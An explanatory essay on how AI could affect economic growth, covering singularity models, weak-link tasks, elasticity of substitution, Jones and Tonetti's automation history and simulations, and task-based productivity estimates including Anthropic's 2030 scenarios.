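### What a model singularity means

Like Roodman, Ord reads a singularity as a sign that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it, such as a physical limit or a shortage of data. The model can be accurate for a thousandfold improvement and wrong after that. It doesn't give the peak growth rate or final level that a GDP forecast would need.

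Ord also argues that the standard equations make a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because they treat improvement as continuous. AI researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. A singularity requires infinitely many of these rounds in a finite time, so the length of a round must shrink towards zero. If rounds stay the same length, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvement in each round.

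In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where the rounds do shrink. If computers first double in speed in two years and then do their own research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years. If no round can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run can last today, the computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months and then double every three months.

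In the ten-year example, if improvements take effect only once every six months, technology in year ten reaches about 2,400 times its starting level instead of becoming infinite. That is still 16 times the level it would reach with steady growth. Progress is therefore still fast without the singularity, and Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

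One measure of AI performance may go to infinity while GDP barely changes. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in a thousand, and eventually none. The number of tasks between mistakes rises to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 99 to 100 percent. If the AI's contribution to GDP depends on that share, eliminating mistakes raises the contribution by about 1 percent.

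### More researchers than research can use

The formula assumes that adding researchers always speeds up research, however many there already are. Even with λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would speed up research a thousandfold and fit a year's progress into about nine hours. This can't be right if a single experiment takes a week. The problem could arise in practice. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one such company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI reaches that level at today's running costs.

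Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at any one time. Some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers also need a million different things to do and a way to combine what they learn. For example, engineers in a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were.

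Better tools raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done at once. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to a production line simultaneously, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. If such tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds and growth accelerates towards a singularity. If they improve somewhat more slowly, this still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

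Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, because AI researchers can share everything they know instantly and may develop better judgment than people about which ideas to try. But he argues that we can't use past growth in software and research staff to predict how millions of AI researchers would work together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. His objection to the evidence weakens any precise timeline, such as six years, more than it weakens the case for faster progress.

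Research also needs computing power for experiments. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training that never directly became a product, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The research group Forethought has simulated automated AI research with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, assuming that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. On that assumption, if the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep progress at its current pace.

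The crucial unknown is whether experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. Chan and colleagues say that if they must, the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. One reason to think experiments must grow is that small ones can mislead researchers about what works at a large scale. But researchers already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so we can't use its 49 percent figure to answer this question.

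### Why GDP might not follow

For AI research to accelerate, AI only has to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that improve AI software from the "broad" ones that raise output across the economy, and they think the narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and has more difficulty where feedback is slow or expensive, as in biology.

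Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises GDP by 0.01 percent. In the ten-year example, AI technology grows 50 percent a year at the start and 500 percent a year by year nine, so its contribution to GDP growth rises from 0.5 to 5 percentage points. But if the improvements increasingly help only with AI research, the GDP gain from each 1 percent improvement might shrink to 0.001 percent over the same period. AI technology would then still contribute 0.5 points in year nine, despite growing ten times as fast as at the start.

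Even AI that is better than people at everything would face some delays. Chan and colleagues mention the time it takes to run scientific experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulation. An AI could design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients one at a time. These delays are one reason forecasts of the economic value of research done by AI can differ so much. In Anthropic's growth model, such research has only a small effect.

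There is little direct evidence on how GDP responds to better AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, or about 0.27 percentage points a year. If GDP responded in proportion, AI progress ten times as fast would add 2.7 percentage points to annual growth. That is well above the high estimate for climate change, but it would leave world growth at around 6 percent, far below 30 percent.

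GDP could rise more than proportionally as AI improves. Firms may have barely begun to use what AI can already do, and a research boom could produce systems that learn new jobs quickly, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible. Forecasters who expect it should state how much GDP rises for a given improvement in AI, because no estimate of r gives that number.

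## How tasks that stay human slow growth down

How much GDP rises when AI improves depends largely on the tasks people still have to do. If an AI reads a hospital's scans in seconds but nurses still have to move, wash and reassure patients, the hospital can treat only as many people as its nurses can care for. Economists call such tasks weak links. They are essential and improve slowly, so they hold back total output however fast other tasks improve.

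The idea is also called O-ring theory. As Conversable Economist explains, Kremer developed it partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, and better engines would not have saved the shuttle.

Jones applies the same reasoning to computers. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

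### The production formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose production takes two equally important tasks, done in amounts X and Z. Output Y is then

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With more tasks, the formula has one term for each, weighted by its importance. It becomes much simpler at an elasticity of 0.5, because the exponents are then −1:

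Y = 1 ÷ (½/X + ½/Z)

If X and Z are both 1, output is 1. If machines make X ten times as large, output rises to 1.8, and if they make it a thousand times as large, output rises to just below 2. Output can't pass 2 however large X gets, because Z hasn't changed. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling, and a tenfold increase in X multiplies output by 3.2 and a thousandfold increase by 32. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling is 1.35.

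### When part of the economy becomes infinitely productive

The ceiling gives a quick way to test claims about AI. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that used to account for a share s of all costs. At an elasticity of 0.5, and if everyone else keeps doing the same work as before, GDP multiplies by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If the workers and equipment that used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, those get 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many inputs. This multiplies GDP by the same factor again, for a total gain of 1 ÷ (1 − s)².

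Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If producing it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 2 percent, or by 4 percent if everyone who now produces software found equally useful work elsewhere. Either gain would happen only once. If the same happened to half the economy, GDP would double, or quadruple if the workers found equally useful work elsewhere, and the effect on annual growth would depend on how many years the change took.

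| Share of the economy | Freed workers | GDP multiplies by | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stay idle | 1.02 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 2% | Move to other tasks | 1.04 | 0.4% | 0.13% |
| 50% | Stay idle | 2 | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 50% | Move to other tasks | 4 | 14.9% | 4.7% |

These rates come on top of baseline growth. Growth depends as much on workers moving to other tasks as on the machines, and that move is unlikely to happen quickly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind Anthropic's three growth scenarios. In the "extreme" scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, so the economy would still be missing part of the gain from workers moving to other tasks.

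These gains depend on the elasticity of substitution, but people often quote them without it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work would raise GDP by about 18 percent, assuming that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and that the elasticity is 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19 percent from Jones's published essay, but there cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, whereas an elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of 100 percent for the same share of inputs.

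Neither figure accounts for workers changing jobs. In the first example, if all the displaced cognitive workers moved to the remaining jobs, they would double the labour there. Even with no extra machinery, the gain would rise from 18 percent to nearly 50 percent.

### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks on studies of how easily firms replace labour with machinery. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be no higher than these estimates. When wages rise, firms can give whole tasks to machines, which makes labour and machinery look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

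Spending on computers provides a second check. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as its price collapsed. In US private business, the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts this decline. But the figures date from December 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres. They also describe computers that did a limited range of tasks, so they are weaker evidence about machines that could do most other tasks.

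### What automation has contributed since 1950

Machines have made people much richer, which may seem odd if weak links are so important. Jones and Tonetti explain this with a model that builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

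Firms switch to a machine at the point where it costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. If a task costs 100 dollars either way this year and machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than workers, the machine will save roughly 3.60 dollars next year and about 30 dollars after ten years. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is then

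TFP growth = baseline improvement + machines' share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, baseline growth was −0.1 percent a year, machines' share of income averaged 35 percent, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the baseline. Multiplying that share by the extra improvement and adding the baseline gives growth of 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from better machines.

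They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared, because growth came mainly from automating, one after another, the tasks that held back output. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and their share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42 percent.

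For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti had to know which tasks firms had automated and when. No official statistics cover this, so they used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that looks up sources and writes reports, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature, which they had considered. For car making, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950, then to estimate how far firms had automated each one in 1957, 1967 and so on up to 2017. They averaged the answers for each year. For private business as a whole, they estimated that tasks were on average 33 percent automated in 1950, 55 percent in 1975 and 81 percent in 2023.

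By these figures, people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 but earned 58 percent of income. Weak links would be expected to produce this pattern, because scarce tasks are expensive. The s in the formula has to be a share of costs rather than of tasks, because using machines' 81 percent share of tasks would give a far larger gain than using their 42 percent share of costs.

The AI tool's estimates are the least secure part of the calculation. If automation actually happened at half the pace the tool reported, the machines' minimum extra improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation no longer has to account for much of past growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error. The prompt for car making also includes an instruction to consider the share of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version.

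The results have already changed between versions. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave machines' extra improvement as 5 points or more, but the March version gives 3 or more across industries. A summary of a talk the same month, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. The finding that automation mattered a great deal is therefore more reliable than the 87 percent figure.

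### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then use their model to simulate future growth, with automation speeding up research as well as production. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950. Growth in GDP per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. That amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over the 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, which would roughly offset climate change at the upper end of the 0.1 to 0.3 point range.

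That comparison may understate AI's effect, because it assumes that growth would have stayed at 2 percent without AI. Jones raises the possibility that electricity, engines and semiconductors kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the next such technology. If growth without AI would have fallen to 1.5 percent, AI's effect in this simulation would be about 0.8 percentage points a year.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers, instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. The US economy has grown more slowly than that so far, and the International Monetary Fund forecasts 2.3 percent growth for 2026, even before subtracting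 population growth. If the economy does switch to this path, it will do so later than in the simulation.

Both simulations have three variants, in which machines eventually take over every task, all but a vanishing share, or all but 3 percent. If 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. In the slower simulation, where automation continues at its old pace, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so people can agree about growth this century even if they disagree about whether AI will ever replace kindergarten teachers.

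Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his essay, Jones (2026) says growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to the translation, Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after completing the essay, and is on leave from Stanford.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

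Critics object most strongly to the assumed pace of automation. Since 1950, firms have automated about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and about 4 percent in the computer industry. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns many kinds of task could have had much effect. He or she expects robots to match typical workers by around 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. In the faster simulation in Jones's newer slides, from May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

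The forecast requires automation to happen much faster than it has in the past. For the share of tasks done by people to fall from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2030, firms would have to automate about a third of the remaining tasks every year. The main evidence that this could happen is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, but those tasks are done on a computer. The author claims that the trend will extend to physical work, but has no comparable record to support this.

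Automation has sometimes taken longer than expected. Self-driving cars are only now spreading, more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them. Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. But the pace of automation can change, and Jones and Tonetti's figures show it speeding up considerably in the software industry.

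In the simulations, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that companies have strong reasons to concentrate research on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Jones and Tonetti accept part of this in their historical accounts, which assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If AI makes it easier to aim research at particular tasks, the last bottlenecks could disappear sooner than the simulations suggest.

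The same essay suggests that AI might make people better at the tasks they keep. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better machines don't improve a worker's skill at purely human tasks. But if AI helped a nurse look after 3 percent more patients each year, the limit that nursing places on growth would rise from 0.5 percent to 3 percent. The essay acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

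Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, because adding an essential task to a weak-link model can reduce output, which would make every invention look harmful. They treat new methods as better ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also tried a version of the model with new goods, and many of the predictions were the same.

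The fixed list could bias the results in either direction. A list of tasks that already existed in 1950 leaves out newer work such as designing websites, much of which people still do, so the 81 percent probably overstates how much of today's work machines have taken over. New human tasks could keep appearing, which would slow growth further, but companies could also build new industries that need hardly any human work. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point, arguing that factories can expand even if nobody automates dementia care or professional sport. That is true, but GDP includes care and sport as well as factory output, so the tasks that stay human could still slow its growth.

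The assumed elasticity matters as well. Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback from automation in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Their rule of thumb is

strength ≈ (workers' yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

If workers improve 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, GDP grows 3 percent and the elasticity is 0.3, the strength is about 1. An elasticity of 0.5 raises it to 1.3, and one of 0.7 raises it to 2.1. The time until output becomes infinite is roughly 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × (strength − 1)), the same formula as for automated research. If GDP per person initially grows 2 percent a year, that is about 170 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and 47 years at 0.7. The slow forecast therefore holds at a moderately higher elasticity, but not at the top of the published range.

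Weak links also don't prevent fast growth if automation is quick enough. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent. The limit formula can give a similar result. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP doubles if machines make 30 percent of the economy infinitely productive and everyone they replace moves to other tasks. If that takes four years, growth is nearly 20 percent a year. Growth then stops unless machines take over more tasks.

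### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an AI-driven explosion with innocent-looking numbers. They argue that such a model relies on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
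4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

They doubt that all five will hold within 10 to 15 years, so their baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which they stress is not a forecast. This is far above the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Compared with 2 percent growth, AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points a year in this baseline. That effect is at least twice as large as the high estimate for climate change and about ten times as large as the more likely estimates.

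**Fast automation.** The limit formula shows how much of the economy machines would have to take over. The table assumes 15 years, baseline growth of 2 percent and an elasticity of 0.5. It leaves out extra growth from new inventions or from more machinery for the remaining tasks.

| Average growth over 15 years | Share made infinitely productive, freed workers idle | Share if they move to other tasks |
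|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 33% | 18% |
| 10% | 68% | 43% |
| 15% | 83% | 59% |
| 30% | 97% | 84% |

Moll and Imas's baseline therefore assumes a great deal of automation. Growth of 10 percent would require machines to take over roughly half the economy, which is difficult with software alone if cognitive work is only a third of GDP. A short burst of growth requires less automation, and in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent a year when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. This assumption seems the most likely to fail, since no economy has ever automated that fast.

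Explosive technology growth depends on whether automated research can outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But double-digit growth doesn't strictly require it. If digital workers cost as little as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, people could reach 30 percent growth just by building more of them. Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is therefore too strong, although faster research would make the other four easier to satisfy.

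The writer Martin Ford has argued that full automation would eventually shrink the economy, because workers are also customers. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses this argument. But when a machine replaces a worker, the income goes to the machine's owner, who can spend or invest it. Demand falls short only if owners do neither, and central banks can usually respond by cutting interest rates.

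The shift in income from workers to owners of capital could still be severe. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages would then fall unless GDP rose by at least a third. Owners of capital would have to buy a larger share of what the economy produces, or governments would have to redistribute some of their income.

Firms have been willing to invest in AI, but the effect on GDP has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the AI-related stock market boom brings the total to 0.6 percent. Both figures are increases in the level of GDP, not in its growth rate, and Furman warns that they could reverse if share prices fell. He also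 notes that the economy was already near full employment, so extra demand from AI partly pushes up interest rates and displaces other investment, such as housing. Rapid growth would need AI to raise what the economy can produce, and Furman sees only small and debatable signs of that.

Cyberattacks, like climate damage, lower growth year after year only if they cause lasting losses. In an economy where machines do all the work, attacks that destroyed 3 percent of all machinery every year would act like extra wear and tear and lower annual growth by about 3 percentage points. Jones adds that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because AI has to strengthen nearly every link to produce a boom, while an attacker has to break only one, for instance by hacking the financial system. This is a good reason to worry about a sudden crash, but a weaker reason to expect steady growth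 to stay below 10 percent, because attackers would have to cause huge, lasting damage every year.

### Whether spending shifts to what machines cannot do

The remaining assumption is that people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. This is less obvious but may matter as much as fast automation. GDP growth is an average of the growth of every good and service and, as Trammell points out, weights each by its share of spending. If machines make some goods so cheaply that people spend little on them, even very fast growth in those goods adds little to GDP.

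Suppose people spend half their money on machine-made goods, whose output grows 30 percent a year, and half on services provided by people, whose output grows 1 percent. The table shows GDP growth in later years, depending on how willing people are to replace those services with machine-made goods.

| Year | Share spent on machines' goods, elasticity 0.5 | GDP growth, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
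|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 13.7% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 22% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| 15 | 2% | 1.6% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, growth is in double digits for only three years, even though growth in machine-made goods never slows. Over 15 years it averages 5.6 percent, not far above Moll and Imas's baseline. Neither the peak nor the average would be high enough to count as explosive, although people would have 51 times as many machine-made goods.

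Moll and Imas name three kinds of spending that could become dominant: messy jobs that machines can't do, services that people want from other people, and goods that depend on scarce physical inputs. The fall in computers' share of income since 2000 is an earlier example of such a shift.

The example understates growth because it keeps workers in their old jobs. If people whose jobs had disappeared moved into human services, those services would grow faster than 1 percent while the move lasted. Spending could also shift toward what machines make, even as it got cheaper, if AI produced treatments that added decades of healthy life or robots that cared for people so well that few insisted on a human. The economy would then be closer to the right-hand column, where growth accelerates.

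Forecasters who expect growth of 10 percent or more should therefore say what people will spend their money on in year ten, and who or what will supply it. Trammell argues that self-replicating, general-purpose robots could make prosperity explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse. A forecast of GDP alone could then be a very poor guide to how much people's lives would change.

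## How to project AI's effect over the next few years

A forecast for 2030 can start from things people can already measure: which tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for them, and how much it saves when they do.

### Multiplying four numbers

The simplest method estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks where AI pays for itself × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

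The last number is needed because AI mainly saves working time, and wages are only part of what a task costs. The method relies on Hulten's theorem. If accounting makes up 2 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10 percent, the theorem implies that TFP rises by 10 percent of 2 percent, or 0.2 percent. The theorem is exact only for small changes, and it overstates large gains when tasks are hard to substitute for one another.

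Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses the formula to estimate the gain at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses the same formula and gets 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side and includes a calculator for trying others.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
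|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share where AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

The tenfold gap comes from moderate disagreements about several inputs, which multiply together, and no single input explains it. If Acemoglu had used 60 percent for exposure and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 0.2 points a year.

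### Which inputs have aged

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly reduce the time each task takes. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. The 60 percent is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

Korinek and colleagues cite a measure of actual AI use, based on work-related conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. By late 2025, people were making significant use of Claude for tasks that account for about 14 percent of work, even though the measure gives only half weight to tasks where AI just assists. AI had already reached most of the 20 percent that Acemoglu allowed it for a decade, so his figure now looks too low.

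Acemoglu's 23 percent figure is even more out of date. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that share constant for ten years, but Aghion and Bunel point out that computing gets cheaper. In the vision study's projections, the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years if costs fell 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

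Prices have recently fallen faster than that. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that businesses paid 41 percent less per million tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process) in August 2026 than in March. The figures come from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Some of the drop probably reflects firms choosing cheaper models, but a constant 23 percent is still hard to defend. Acemoglu's estimate would be 0.23 percentage points a year if he used 80 percent instead and kept his other inputs the same.

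The evidence on cost savings is less clear. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a study that found a 56 percent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because he considered the task too narrow. Their average of 40 percent implies that they used a gain of about 25 percent for customer service, rather than 14 percent. The benefit in customer service grew over the first few months.

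Estimates based on AI conversations are much larger. Korinek and colleagues cite one that implies people finish tasks about five times as fast with Claude. Their own scenarios start from gains of 35 to 57 percent, which are closer to the results of field trials. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that applying the same kind of formula to Anthropic's usage data gave 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Estimates from conversations are likely to be high, since people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at, and the transcript doesn't show how long they spent fixing the answer.

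This input is also easy to enter in the wrong units. If a worker produces 40 percent more per hour, the labour cost of each task falls by 29 percent, whereas if the worker needs 40 percent less time per task, the cost falls by 40 percent and output per hour rises by 67 percent.

Newer work has moved towards the higher estimate. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project the gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. In 2024, the same economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points.

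We can roughly check a projection against earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel calculate that annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom around 2000. In both cases the extra growth later disappeared. Aghion and Bunel expect the same to happen with AI once firms have finished adopting it, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, an effect the formula leaves out.

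### From productivity to GDP

These results are for TFP, while the climate estimates are for GDP. Higher productivity also encourages more investment in machinery and buildings, which raises GDP further. If capital eventually grows in step with output, the GDP gain is roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, about 60 percent.

Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 percent then becomes a GDP gain of 1.1 percent over ten years, or 0.1 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent becomes about 11 percent, or 1.1 points a year, which is close to the high climate estimate. Comparing their TFP figure of 0.68 points a year with that climate estimate, which is for GDP, would wrongly make AI's effect look a third smaller.

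### The inputs to Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, starts from nearly the same formula. Korinek and colleagues let the inputs change over time and add a model of how workers change jobs. Their scenarios cover only the United States and end at the start of 2030.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
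|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra output per hour where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

"Work" here means the tasks people did before AI, weighted by pay. The mid-2026 figures for reach and use draw on data, while the 2030 figures are assumptions.

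In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which the model uses. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or a TFP gain of 3.2 percent. The full model gives 3.1 percent, so the formula still works well here. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives 14.4 percent and the full model gives 13.4 percent.

The share of work done with AI is the easiest input to get wrong, because most adoption statistics count firms. According to Ramp's figures, which Nolan reports, 56 percent of businesses were paying for AI in August 2026. But a firm that pays for AI may use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore use 10 percent for the share of work. Using 56 percent instead would raise the estimate of AI's effect on TFP so far from 0.3 percent to about 1.6 percent.

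The table also shows that AI use would have to grow 35 percent a year to rise from 1.4 percent of all work to 4 percent in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires 85 percent a year and the extreme one 140 percent. The share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, so most of that growth would have to come from much heavier use by firms that already pay for AI.

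### How work passes from people to machines

The model splits each task into single occasions, such as the review of one contract. On each occasion, a worker does the job without AI, AI helps the worker finish faster, or AI does the whole job. The model assumes that AI cuts costs by the same amount whether it helps workers or replaces them, so the rise in TFP is also the same.

When AI replaces a worker, the whole payment for that job goes to the owners of computers and other capital, even if the firm saves little. Firms then need more capital to do the work, and in the substantial scenario the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Because capital earns about 40 percent of income, this adds about 5.5 percent to GDP, more than the 3.1 percent from higher productivity.

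That makes the supply of capital one of the most important assumptions. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If it grew only 1 percent for the same rise, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent instead of 32 percent. If investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the gain would be 43 percent.

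The model includes no check on whether the country could afford the investment. It starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP. Building it in three and a half years would take roughly half of US GDP each year, on top of the quarter or so that already goes to replacement and normal growth in the model. Much of the money would have to come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is more generous than past saving would suggest, but argue that data centres take only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can pay for them. That is a fair argument for the substantial scenario, where the extra investment is about 14 percent of GDP a year (still a huge boom), but it is much less convincing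 for the extreme scenario.

### How displaced workers find jobs

The model has two groups of workers. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations that AI affects, such as management, sales and office work. The rest are in jobs that AI doesn't affect, such as construction and care. As AI takes over cognitive work, employers need fewer cognitive workers and more workers in the other group.

In the model, pay for cognitive work closes only half of the gap each year to the lower level that would keep everyone in work, so employers first leave vacancies unfilled and then lay people off. Each month, employers in growing occupations advertise between a tenth and half of the extra jobs they need, depending on the scenario.

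It is hard to change occupation quickly, for example from office worker to electrician. Records from 2010 to 2019 suggest that looking for work in the other group is only about 17 percent as effective as looking in one's own. The modest scenario uses that figure, while the other two lower it to 8 and 4 percent on the assumption that many people will be looking for work at the same time.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
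|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
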